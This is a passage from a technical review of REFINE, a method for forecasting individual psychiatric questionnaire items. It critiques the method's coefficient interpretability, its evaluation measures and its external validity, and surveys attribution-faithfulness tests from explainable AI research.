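| 0.2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |

The forecasts are sensible, but a psychiatrist who saw a 10 for restlessness and a 1.25 for sad mood could easily conclude that restlessness was the better predictor.

The stabilised score varies much less between patients than the raw score does. For a single item, multiplying the coefficient by the standard deviation of the stabilised score corrects for this. That standard deviation is r², so the product is r. The table would then show 0.8 for the most stable item and 0.1 for the least stable, in the order a reader would expect. With more than one item, the coefficients' signs also go wrong, and rescaling can't change a sign.

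### Two symptoms and a reversed sign

Consider a questionnaire with only two items, sad mood and low energy, both standardised. At either visit, the two items correlate at 0.5. Between visits, each item correlates at 0.5 with itself and at 0.4 with the other item. Patients with low energy at baseline therefore tend to have worse mood later.

An ordinary regression of later mood on the two baseline answers needs a weight a for mood and a weight b for energy that reproduce these correlations:

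$$a+0.5\,b=0.5,\qquad 0.5\,a+b=0.4$$

The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. An extra point of sad mood at baseline raises the forecast for later sad mood by 0.4, and an extra point of low energy raises it by 0.2. In the regression for later low energy, the two coefficients are swapped.

Because the correlations are symmetrical, regressing the baseline answers on the later ones gives the same weights, so B and the decoder are

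$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.2\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3.33&-1.67\\-1.67&3.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The cross-item coefficient has changed from +0.2 to −1.67. If we read the decoder as a statement about patients, low energy at intake would be a good sign for mood, but in the data it is a bad sign.

Now take a patient whose baseline scores are 2 for sad mood and 0 for low energy, so this person is very sad but has average energy. The best linear forecast is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for mood and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for energy. Multiplying by B gives stabilised scores of 0.40 for mood and 0.32 for energy. The decoder then recovers the forecasts:

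- mood: 3.33 × 0.40 − 1.67 × 0.32 = 0.8
- energy: −1.67 × 0.40 + 3.33 × 0.32 = 0.4

This patient reported nothing unusual about energy, yet the stabilised energy score of 0.32 is nearly as high as the stabilised mood score. With these correlations, the preprocessor computes stabilised energy as 0.16 times the mood answer plus 0.20 times the energy answer, so the entire energy score comes from the mood answer.

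The same formula explains the reversed sign. An extra point on the raw energy item raises stabilised energy by 0.20 and stabilised mood by 0.16. The mood forecast therefore changes by 3.33 × 0.16 − 1.67 × 0.20 = +0.2, which matches the ordinary regression. The coefficient of −1.67 applies to stabilised energy, so the effect of the raw answer also depends on the preprocessor.

Readers normally interpret a coefficient as the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. That interpretation makes little sense for these stabilised items, because their correlation with each other is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the raw answers. To raise stabilised mood by one point without changing stabilised energy, a patient's raw mood score would have to rise by about 14 standard deviations and their raw energy score fall by about 11, which is impossible on items scored from 0 to 3.

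I chose these correlations for easy arithmetic, and the size of the effect depends on them. If the correlation across items and visits were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the cross-item coefficients would be zero in both the regression and the decoder. If it were 0.1, the regression weight would be −0.2 and the decoder coefficient about +0.63, so the sign would flip from negative to positive instead.

With 16 items the pattern is less regular, but one result carries over. Suppose every weight in B is positive, as it might be if all the symptoms rise and fall together. B times its inverse must have zeros off the diagonal. So the decoder's coefficients for the sad mood forecast, each multiplied by the matching positive weight in any other item's row of B, must add up to zero, which is possible only if some of the coefficients are negative. Each of the 16 forecasts would therefore have at least one negative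 coefficient, even though no symptom at baseline predicted an improvement in any other. A real B would probably have a few negative weights, in which case the rule would no longer hold exactly.

### Weights and patterns

Brain-imaging researchers, whose preprocessing inspired REFINE, had a similar problem with their linear models. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) starts with an example of two sensors. One picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best model has weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who took large weights as evidence of brain activity would conclude that both sensors record it, though the second does not.

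In their next example, two sensors are used to distinguish two experimental conditions. The first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second only 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first because the second helps to cancel noise that both pick up. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

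They distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model computes the quantity of interest from the measurements, and its weights, which they call filters, describe how to combine the measurements. A forward model describes how the quantity of interest appears in each measurement. They call its coefficients activation patterns and argue that only these can be read as showing where a signal is present and in which direction. We can't infer from the sign of a filter weight whether that measurement goes up or down with the outcome.

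A filter can be converted into a pattern. If W holds the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the model's outputs, then the patterns are

$$A=\Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_s^{-1}$$

With a single output, this is the covariance between the output and each measurement, up to a constant. In the second example, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second sensor.

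REFINE's decoder is a backward model, with the stabilised items as its measurements and the forecasts as its outputs. Haufe and colleagues show that when a backward model has as many outputs as inputs, as the decoder does, the formula reduces to the transposed inverse of the weights. The decoder's weights are the inverse of B, so the result is B with its rows and columns swapped. In the two-item example, the pattern for the mood forecast is therefore 0.4 for stabilised mood and 0.2 for stabilised energy.

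REFINE computes the more readable matrix, B, in its first step, then inverts it to get the decoder it presents for inspection. Publishing B next to the decoder would be a practical improvement. Each column gives the best linear reconstruction of one baseline answer from the later answers. For baseline mood, this is 0.4 times later mood plus 0.2 times later energy. The entries of B can still mislead in the same way as the decoder's, because each is a regression weight adjusted for all the other later answers. A table of simple correlations between the visits would avoid this, but would count the overlap between symptoms many times over.

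The conversion only helps with the second stage, because B describes how forecasts and stabilised items are related, not how the forest produced the stabilised items from the raw answers.

### Suppressor variables

The heartbeat sensor is a suppressor variable, an input that is not associated with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. The model would give age a substantial weight, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the disease becomes more or less common as people get older.

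In the two-item example, stabilised energy acts similarly to a suppressor in the decoder. The stabilised mood score contains part of the energy answer, and the negative coefficient on stabilised energy subtracts some of that part. Low energy isn't a suppressor in this strict sense, though, because it does predict later mood.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one case) and several other post hoc methods can also give importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived this mathematically for a simple problem with two correlated inputs. For Shapley values, the result may depend on how the analyst defines the payoff. A clinician who used SHAP instead of REFINE's coefficients would therefore still have to consider suppressors.

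Haufe, Wilming and colleagues extend the criticism to models that people regard as interpretable by design, including linear models and decision trees. In their view, nobody can interpret a model's weights unambiguously without knowing how the inputs relate to each other and to the outcome. They grant that sparse models, in which most weights are zero, leave fewer inputs to investigate. REFINE's decoder lacks this advantage because inverting a matrix usually leaves few zeros or none.

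I think this criticism is right about what people want from coefficients, but it can be taken too far. The −1.67 correctly describes what the decoder does with the stabilised energy score, and an auditor would need it to reproduce the forecast. But it doesn't show whether low energy at the first visit is a good or a bad sign for mood, which a psychiatrist is much more likely to want to know.

It is also unclear how much suppressors matter for real questionnaires. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from each field, in which investigators know which inputs are related to the outcome. For REFINE, that would mean simulating questionnaires with the correlations found in STAR\*D and comparing the signs of the decoder's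 coefficients with the relationships built into the data.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) later extended the weight-to-pattern conversion to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates a model with a linear one near a single case, then converts the linear model's weights. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark for explanation methods, PatternLocal gave fewer false attributions than the other methods tested. An analyst could try it on REFINE's forest, but it would explain each patient separately, and Strobl designed REFINE to make such explanations unnecessary.

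### What the matrix is good for

The decoder still has some advantages. It is the same for every patient, so two psychiatrists who discuss it are discussing the same 256 numbers, whereas SHAP would produce 288 new ones for each patient. A research group can also publish its decoder, and another group can estimate its own and compare the two.

Together with B, it also summarises how the answers at two visits relate. If B showed that later appetite was needed to reconstruct baseline suicidal thoughts, a psychiatrist might want to check whether someone had mislabelled a column. Comparing B at week two with B at week twelve would show which symptoms remain distinct during treatment and which become harder to tell apart. These are useful facts about a group of patients on citalopram, but they don't explain any one forecast.

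The stabilised scores may be more useful to a clinician than the coefficients. A clinic could display them beside the raw answers, and large disagreements would be easy to see. The raw numbers need rescaling first, because stabilised scores are so much smaller. In the two-item example, stabilised scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the patient with scores of 2 and 0 would look like this:

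| Item | Raw answer | Stabilised score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sad mood | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Low energy | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A psychiatrist would notice that the model treats this patient as having clearly low energy, although the patient reported average energy. That might be a reasonable correction, given how sad the patient is, or it might be a mistake about someone who really does have plenty of energy. The psychiatrist can ask the patient about it. The psychiatrist could not find this discrepancy by looking at the coefficient matrix alone, because the matrix is the same for every patient.

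### Tracing a forecast back to the raw answers

The display would not show why the model raised the energy score. To find out, a user has to explain the forest as well as the decoder.

One way to relate the decoder's coefficients to a patient's answers is to compute attributions for each stabilised item and pass them through the decoder. Butler and colleagues treat attribution as a linear operation, so the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. They show this for Integrated Gradients, which relies on the slope of the model's output. A forest's output changes in steps and has no useful slope, so Integrated Gradients won't work here. Shapley values are also linear, as long as the payoff is the model's average output for a given set of known inputs, so SHAP would work.

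Suppose a patient has a baseline score of 2 for sad mood and 1 for low energy, and the reference patient has average scores on both. The stabilised scores are 0.56 and 0.52, and the mood forecast is 1.0. An attribution that stops at the decoder would divide the forecast like this:

- stabilised mood: 3.33 × 0.56 = +1.87
- stabilised energy: −1.67 × 0.52 = −0.87

Going back to the raw answers changes the result. The mood answer contributes 0.40 to stabilised mood and 0.32 to stabilised energy, and the energy answer contributes 0.16 and 0.20. Passing these through the decoder gives:

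- mood answer: 3.33 × 0.40 − 1.67 × 0.32 = +0.8
- energy answer: 3.33 × 0.16 − 1.67 × 0.20 = +0.2

Both lists add up to 1.0, but only the second describes what the patient said. In that list, low energy makes the predicted mood slightly worse.

For the full questionnaire, the result is the same 288 attributions per patient and date that SHAP would give if applied directly to the final forecasts. The decoder therefore saves no work, and the user still needs the patient-by-patient explanations that REFINE was supposed to replace.

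A simpler option is a global explanation, with one set of coefficients for all patients. The analyst could run REFINE on a large group of patients and regress its forecasts on their raw answers, age and sex. In the two-item example, this would recover the 0.4 and 0.2 exactly. With a real forest the fit would be imperfect, and the analyst should report how much of the variation in the forecasts it misses, since that part comes from interactions and other nonlinear effects. If the fit missed very little, a psychiatrist could reasonably use these coefficients in place of the decoder's.

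The regression would also have rows for age and sex, which the decoder lacks. From a large coefficient for age, the psychiatrist would at least learn that the forest uses it. She still could not tell whether age predicts the course of the depression or only helps in interpreting the other answers, as it does with blood pressure.

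## How item-level attribution was tested on three groups of patients

Strobl tested REFINE on people at high risk of psychosis, depressed patients taking citalopram, and a general sample of adolescents. Nobody knows how much each baseline item contributes to a later symptom in these people, so he couldn't check the attributions directly. Instead, he measured forecast accuracy and used two indirect measures of whether a method's features behave like cleaned-up versions of the original items.

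### The three measures

Forward correlation is the correlation between the forecast and the observed score for an item at a given follow-up date.

In backward correlation, the analyst tries to reconstruct the quantities that a method derives from the baseline answers, using ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) on the follow-up answers. For REFINE, these quantities are the stabilised items. If stabilised insomnia contains only the lasting part of a patient's insomnia, the analyst should be able to reconstruct much of it from the later answers.

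Strobl uses cosine similarity to check whether each item keeps its own meaning. He compares the contribution matrix, which has one cell for every pairing of a baseline item with a follow-up item, with a copy in which every cell off the diagonal is zero. A value of 1 would mean that each follow-up item depends only on the same item at baseline, so that later insomnia, for example, depends only on baseline insomnia. He doesn't expect a value of 1, because symptoms influence each other, and he considers the measure most informative at the earliest follow-ups.

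The formula is simpler than it sounds. Let C be the contribution matrix, D its diagonal part, and ‖·‖ the size of a matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. D equals C on the diagonal and is zero elsewhere, so

$$\cos(C,D)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}D_{ij}}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert D\rVert}=\frac{\lVert D\rVert^2}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert D\rVert}=\frac{\lVert D\rVert}{\lVert C\rVert}$$

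The cosine is the size of the diagonal divided by the size of the whole matrix. Every coefficient is squared, so a cross-item coefficient of −0.5 has the same effect as one of +0.5.

### The competing methods

Strobl compared REFINE with four other methods. XGBoost builds boosted trees, and GPBoost combines boosted trees with a statistical model of grouped data. Strobl explained the predictions of both with SHAP values. MGCV is an additive model, which predicts with a sum of curves that each depend on one input. AICNN is a neural network that, like REFINE, ends by applying a linear step to features aligned with the original inputs.

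He also tested the two altered versions of REFINE mentioned earlier, one with a refitted decoder and one with least squares in place of the forest. Researchers call these ablations, because removing one component shows whether it matters.

For each cohort, he drew 100 bootstrap resamples, picking patients at random with replacement until each resample was as large as the original sample. Some patients therefore appear several times in a resample, and about 37% don't appear at all. He trained each method on the patients drawn and computed the correlations on those left out. With 309 patients, he had roughly 195 different people for training and 114 for testing, and fewer for visits that some of them missed.

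### Results in the three cohorts

The psychosis cohort comes from NAPLS-3, a North American study of people aged 12 to 30 with early warning signs of psychosis. Strobl forecast all 19 items of the Scale of Prodromal Symptoms, which a clinician fills in, at seven time points from month 2 to month 24. NAPLS-3 enrolled 710 people at high risk, according to *Associations between attenuated auditory p300 event‐related potential and cognitive basic symptoms*, but fewer than half of them (309) had complete baseline data.

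The depression cohort is the STAR\*D group from the earlier sections. The adolescents come from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which reassessed them every two years. Their items are 11 physical measures: height, weight, waist, two blood pressure measures, heart rate, growth spurt, body hair, acne and two hormones.

| Cohort | People | Items | Follow-up | Best forward correlation | Best backward correlation | Best cosine |
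|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPLS-3 | 309 | 19 | 2 to 24 months | REFINE, at most dates | REFINE | REFINE |
| STAR\*D | 3,697 | 16 | up to 16 weeks | MGCV | REFINE | REFINE |
| ABCD | 3,114 | 11 | 6 years | MGCV, narrowly | REFINE | REFINE, at the first follow-up |

Strobl plots the correlations as curves and describes their order in the text without giving the values. The only score he states there is a cosine above 0.8 on STAR\*D, in the passage on weeks 2 and 4. He also reports running times of under five seconds on NAPLS-3 and about 30 seconds on STAR\*D.

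The MGCV result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The abstract says that REFINE outperforms other interpretable approaches, but an additive model, which people can also read, forecast better in the two larger cohorts. A QIDS-SR item takes only four values, so each curve in the additive model comes down to four numbers. A psychiatrist could look up how moving from 1 to 2 on insomnia changes the forecast for sad mood. REFINE's decoder can't show this because the preprocessor transforms the item scores first.

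Strobl's case for REFINE therefore depends on the combination of measures. He plots forward against backward correlation and places REFINE on the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both. But the method with the best forward correlation is always on that frontier, so MGCV, which has the highest on STAR\*D and ABCD, must also be there. Whether REFINE is the better choice depends on how much the other two measures matter.

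### What the ablations showed

Replacing the forest with least squares made the forecasts worse in all three cohorts, substantially so on ABCD. This suggests that the relationship between baseline and follow-up isn't purely linear, but it doesn't show that interactions between symptoms matter. An additive model, which fits one curve per input and no interactions, beat REFINE's forest on STAR\*D and ABCD. Most of the useful nonlinearity in those two cohorts could be simple curvature, such as a step from 2 to 3 mattering more than a step from 0 to 1. Interactions may also exist that the forest didn't learn well enough to make up for its weaker handling of smooth trends.

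Inverting B gave a higher cosine than refitting the decoder in every cohort, and better forecasts on NAPLS-3 and STAR\*D. This fits the lemma about the two decoders' errors, but the refitted decoder may simply have been trained on unrepresentative outputs. A forest's outputs are usually much closer to the truth for its own training patients than for new ones, so a decoder refitted on the training patients' outputs would learn the wrong coefficients for new patients. Strobl describes the refit as using features from the same sample, so it may have had this problem. An analyst can avoid it by using, for each patient, only the trees trained without that patient.

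The refitted version and the full model have exactly the same backward correlation on NAPLS-3, so one line hides the other in the plot. This is expected because both use the same forest and differ only in the decoder.

### What backward correlation rewards

Backward correlation is an odd basis for comparing these methods because it is computed on different quantities: item-aligned features for REFINE and AICNN, fitted curves for MGCV, and SHAP values for XGBoost and GPBoost.

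A SHAP value describes how a model used an answer for one patient. It isn't meant to measure a lasting property of the patient, so a low score here isn't a fault in SHAP. For example, if restlessness has almost no effect on a forecast, its SHAP values will be close to zero and consist mostly of noise, which no later questionnaire could reconstruct. That would lower XGBoost's backward correlation even though the SHAP values correctly show that restlessness barely affects the forecast.

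REFINE trains its forest to predict a weighted sum of the later answers. Backward correlation measures how well such a sum can reproduce the forest's output. Using held-out patients makes this a fair test of whether the forest learned its task, but none of the competitors was trained to do that task.

The two-item example from the previous section, with sad mood and low energy, shows how large this advantage can be. All its relationships are linear, so with enough data MGCV and REFINE would make identical forecasts for every patient, but their backward correlations would still differ. MGCV's component for sad mood is then the baseline answer times a constant, and the later answers can reconstruct it with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for REFINE's stabilised mood.

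The extra 0.07 comes from blending the items. In this example, the sum of mood and energy is fairly stable between visits (correlation 0.6), but their difference is not (0.2). Stabilised mood and stabilised energy are both close to the sum, so they correlate with each other at 0.99. A preprocessor that returned the sum for both items would also get 0.60, higher than REFINE by a difference in the third decimal place. A method can therefore raise its backward correlation by turning a questionnaire into a total score, which loses the detail that forecasting every item was supposed to preserve.

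Strobl could have made the comparison fairer by multiplying XGBoost's and MGCV's forecasts by B before scoring them. As the previous section showed, this step turns any model's forecasts into stabilised items, so every method would be scored on the same kind of object. I'd then expect REFINE's lead to shrink a lot.

### How much mixing a high cosine allows

The cosine is meant to detect blending, but whether it can depends on what goes into the contribution matrix. Strobl doesn't specify this for each method, but for REFINE the matrix appears to be the decoder. In that case the cosine does not reflect what the forest does. The decoder in the two-item example has 3.33 on the diagonal and −1.67 off it, which gives a cosine of 0.89. That suggests good separation, even though the two stabilised items the decoder is applied to are almost equal.

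The ordinary regression for the same data has weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and its cosine is also 0.89. Low energy predicts better later mood in one matrix and worse later mood in the other, but the measure can't distinguish them.

With a score of 0.8 on a 16-item questionnaire, the cross-item effects can also be large in total. If each item has a coefficient of 1 on itself and all the cross-item coefficients are the same size, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to cross-item coefficients of about 0.19. Each forecast has 15 of these, which add up to about 2.9. The diagonal does still stand out at 0.8, since a matrix with entries all of equal size would have a cosine of 0.25.

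Squaring causes another problem, because REFINE gives its largest coefficients to its least stable items. If two unrelated items have decoder coefficients of 10 and 1.25, the first supplies 98% of the diagonal's sum of squares, so the cosine would mostly describe the symptom that REFINE forecasts worst.

The identity matrix, the uninformative decoder that the anchoring condition rules out, would also get a perfect score on this measure because its cosine is exactly 1.

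### Missing controls

The most useful missing comparison is with a plain random forest that forecasts the follow-up answers directly. REFINE uses a forest, while the tree-based models it was compared with use boosting, and on a few hundred patients that difference alone could determine which forecasts better. The linear ablation can't test this because it removes the forest and keeps the decoder, whereas a plain forest would remove only the decoder. If the plain forest matched REFINE, as the algebra implies it would, Strobl would have good evidence that the decoder doesn't reduce accuracy. A match would also mean that REFINE's lead on NAPLS-3 doesn't come from the two-stage design.

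An even simpler control would be to forecast that each score stays at its baseline value. Differences between children tend to persist as they grow up, so this forecast might do quite well on ABCD.

Strobl also doesn't report calibration, which is how closely the predicted values match the observed ones. Predictions can correlate perfectly with the observed values and still be poorly calibrated. If four patients go on to score 0, 1, 2 and 3 for suicidal thoughts and the model predicts 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the correlation is 1, but the prediction for the patient who scores 3 is too low by 1.4 points.

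In *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score*, Stefanelli, Oliver and colleagues (2026) report both properties for a questionnaire that identifies people currently at high risk of psychosis. They applied the original coefficients to 1,642 high-risk people and 519 controls from a new international study. The score's C-index, the chance that it ranks a random high-risk person above a random control, was 0.777, compared with about 0.91 in the original sample. They describe the calibration as good, with a slope of 1.003 where 1 is ideal, but they measured it after refitting the intercept and slope to the new sample. Refitting on the same people brings the slope to about 1 almost automatically, so this result is little evidence of how accurate the original probabilities would be in a new clinic.

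No clinician in Strobl's experiments looked at a decoder, a stabilised item or a forecast, so psychiatrists could still misread a matrix that scores high on all three measures. Strobl also didn't connect the forecasts to any decision. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* (2026) goes further by using decision curve analysis, which weighs the patients a model correctly flags against its false alarms and compares the result with treating everyone or no one.

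### How psychiatric models fare on new patients

Every held-out patient in these experiments came from the same cohort as the training patients. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such results can be trusted. It used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, covering 1,513 schizophrenia patients with scores at baseline and week four, to predict who would meet the criteria for remission. The main model was an elastic net, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients and can set some to zero, with 217 predictors available.

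The researchers scored the model by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of remitters and non-remitters it classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. The model averaged 0.72 on its own training patients and 0.60 in cross-validation, which tests on held-out patients from the same trial. On patients from a different trial, it averaged 0.54 and did better than chance in only 3 of the 20 pairs of trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54. Random forests showed the same pattern.

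Strobl's bootstrap test corresponds to the cross-validation stage, where the schizophrenia models still looked useful. Readable coefficients wouldn't have helped, since an elastic net already has them. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may differ too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right data, or that outcomes may depend heavily on the setting. If a feature of the setting is the same for every patient in a trial, such as how they were recruited, a model trained only on that trial can't use it as a predictor.

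Smucny, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, trained models on the NAPLS-3 cohort to predict who would develop psychosis and tested them on its predecessor, NAPLS-2. In an earlier study within NAPLS-3, a random forest had classified 90% of people correctly and identified 79% of those who became psychotic. On NAPLS-2, it classified 77% correctly and identified 41% of those who became psychotic. Only 14% of the NAPLS-2 group became psychotic, so predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been correct for 86% of people.

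Part of that fall may be due to how the earlier model was scored. The earlier accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with each other only if more than a third of the people tested became psychotic, whereas in NAPLS-3 about 10% did. The earlier test data may therefore have included artificial cases, which researchers often add to balance the two groups. Smucny and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting and the many differences between the cohorts. For example, people in NAPLS-2 had more stressful life events and milder suspicions and delusions.

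Other models' performance has dropped by widely varying amounts on outside data. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* found four studies that had tested their models this way, and performance fell in all four. One model lost 2.3% in accuracy, while another's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%. *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator* describes a calculator that predicts psychosis from health records. Its C-index was 0.85 in London and 0.71 in another part of southeast England, even after the researchers had adapted it to the local records.

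For depression, the closest study to the STAR\*D task is *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* by Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025). They trained models on one trial and tested them on another, with 363 participants in all. The outcome was whether symptoms fell by at least half. In patients taking antidepressants, models using only clinical information from the first visit had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.61. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random responder above a random non-responder, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the change in symptoms by week two raised the AUC to between 0.66 and 0.73. Strobl tested REFINE with only first-visit data. To predict symptoms at week twelve, a psychiatrist might gain more from repeating the questions after two weeks than from any preprocessing of the first answers.

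Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, got a more encouraging result. They trained a linear model on 366 depressed inpatients in Münster, using five inputs: neuroticism, extraversion, general functioning, bodily symptoms and emotional abuse in childhood. In nine other samples, the correlation between predicted and actual depression severity was 0.60 overall and never below 0.48. But the model was mostly predicting current severity, which is easier than forecasting. When they compared the same predictions with severity after treatment, the correlation was 0.50 across five samples, ranging from 0.20 to 0.54, and the errors tended to be larger after longer treatments. These figures are for a total score. Single items are noisier, so correlations between predicted and future item scores in a new clinic would probably be lower.

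External validation is still uncommon in this field. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a systematic review, found only seven studies with any. NAPLS-2 would be an obvious first dataset for externally validating REFINE, although only the NAPLS-2 investigators and their collaborators can use it.

A weaker test needs no new data. NAPLS-3 recruited at nine centres, so an analyst could train the model on eight and test it on the ninth. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* did this with clinical data from several German centres, almost all of it single items, and reached a balanced accuracy of 69.2% for predicting impaired functioning over two years. With REFINE, the analyst could also test the coefficients by estimating B separately at each centre, or in groups of centres if some are too small, and checking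 whether the estimates are similar. If the coefficient of low energy for later sad mood were −1.67 in one city and +0.5 in another, a psychiatrist in a third city would have no reason to trust either value, even if the forecasts were accurate.

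## Tests of attribution that use planted answers, perturbation and retraining

A model can forecast well in every new clinic and still come with a wrong explanation. Strobl's three measures can't detect this, because none of them compares an attribution with what the model does when its inputs change. Other tests come closer to detecting it, though most were developed for post hoc methods such as SHAP. These tests plant a known answer in synthetic data, alter a patient's record, scramble the model or retrain it.

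### Data with a known answer

Analysts who generate their own data know which inputs matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables of 5,000 cases with 20 features each. In the simplest table, the outcome depends on weighted sums of five features plus a little noise, and the other 15 are irrelevant. Each relevant feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average, and its correct share of the attribution is the size of that contribution divided by the total for all five. An attribution method scores lower for any share it gives to the irrelevant features.

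Irrelevant inputs are harder for attribution methods to handle when they correlate with relevant ones. The XAI-TRIS images that Gjølbye and colleagues used are 64 × 64 pixels and show a Tetris shape on a noisy background, with the shape's pixels as the right answer. In one version, smoothing makes the background noise correlate with the shape's pixels, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), popular attribution methods give weight to suppressors even when the problem is linear.

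Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a watermark in photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. The network trained on the first set had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so it had learned to use the watermark. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in that network, but they also did so in the other two, including the one trained without watermarks. Whether a picture had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the choice of training set explained at most 3%.

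Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to bright, sharp-edged structures. Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may be correct, though, because watermarks did affect the output of the network trained without them, which did slightly worse on pictures that had them (0.87 against 0.90). The result also provides little evidence about SHAP on a forest, since questionnaire items have no edges or brightness and all five methods were designed for neural networks.

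Planted answers are a flawed test of attribution because they describe the data rather than the model. If two inputs are nearly identical, a network may use only one of them, and a method that correctly reports this will score lower. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs each invented dataset with a handcrafted model that follows the planted rule perfectly. This makes the planted answers correct for the model, but a handcrafted model may behave quite differently from a trained forest. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead derives each feature's importance from how the model responds to an intervention, so its answer key is itself a kind of perturbation test.

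### Changing an answer and rerunning the model

Perturbation tests use real patients' data. Suppose SHAP attributes most of a patient's forecast to sad mood and almost none of it to restlessness. An analyst can replace these two answers with reference values, one at a time, and rerun the model after each replacement. If replacing the restlessness answer changes the forecast more, the attribution is suspect.

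*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common scores of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction drops when the analyst removes the features that the attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency is how much it drops when the analyst keeps only those features. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

A quicker check is whether the attributions add up to the prediction. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, ran it on random forests for four public healthcare datasets. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, reconstructed the forests' scores exactly, and LIME reconstructed them less accurately. But SHAP values add up by construction, so passing this check is weak evidence that the attributions are correct. If a forecast is 1.0 above the reference, attributing the whole 1.0 to the patient's age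 would also pass.

The main problem with perturbation is that it creates unrealistic patients. For example, setting sad mood to 0 for someone who scores 3 on every item produces a patient with severe suicidal thoughts, self-criticism and loss of interest but no sadness. Hardly anyone is like this, so the forest has almost no similar patients to learn from, and its forecast could be off for that reason alone. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites Hooker and colleagues' argument that testers can't tell whether a prediction got worse because information was missing or because the input looked nothing like the training data. The 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (not the 2019 paper with the same main title) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution for images that beat leading methods on existing scores.

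The result also depends on the replacement value. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, explained a network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as the reference, his age and sex mattered a great deal. With other older men as the reference, his sex had no effect and physical activity mattered much more. The second set of attributions did better in a test that replaced features with the average for older men. Both sets may be faithful to the comparisons they make, so a perturbation score partly measures whether the attribution and the test use the same reference.

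### A comparison on hospital records

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attribution methods by comprehensiveness and sufficiency on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The models used diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time to predict death (137,778 patients), length of stay (220,853 samples) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes (179,945 samples).

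They trained three neural networks for each task. StageNet reads a record in order and updates a running summary. A Transformer uses attention, which weights the events in a record by their relevance to one another. StageAttn is StageNet with an added attention layer. All three predicted death well, with AUCs from 0.94 to 0.96. The Transformer predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two.

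Fan and colleagues tested three networks on each of three tasks, which gave nine pairs. For each task, they explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and scored every method, along with a baseline that highlighted features at random, by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The Chefer method combines attention weights with gradients (the slopes of the model's output). It needs an attention layer, so it covers only six pairs.

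| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
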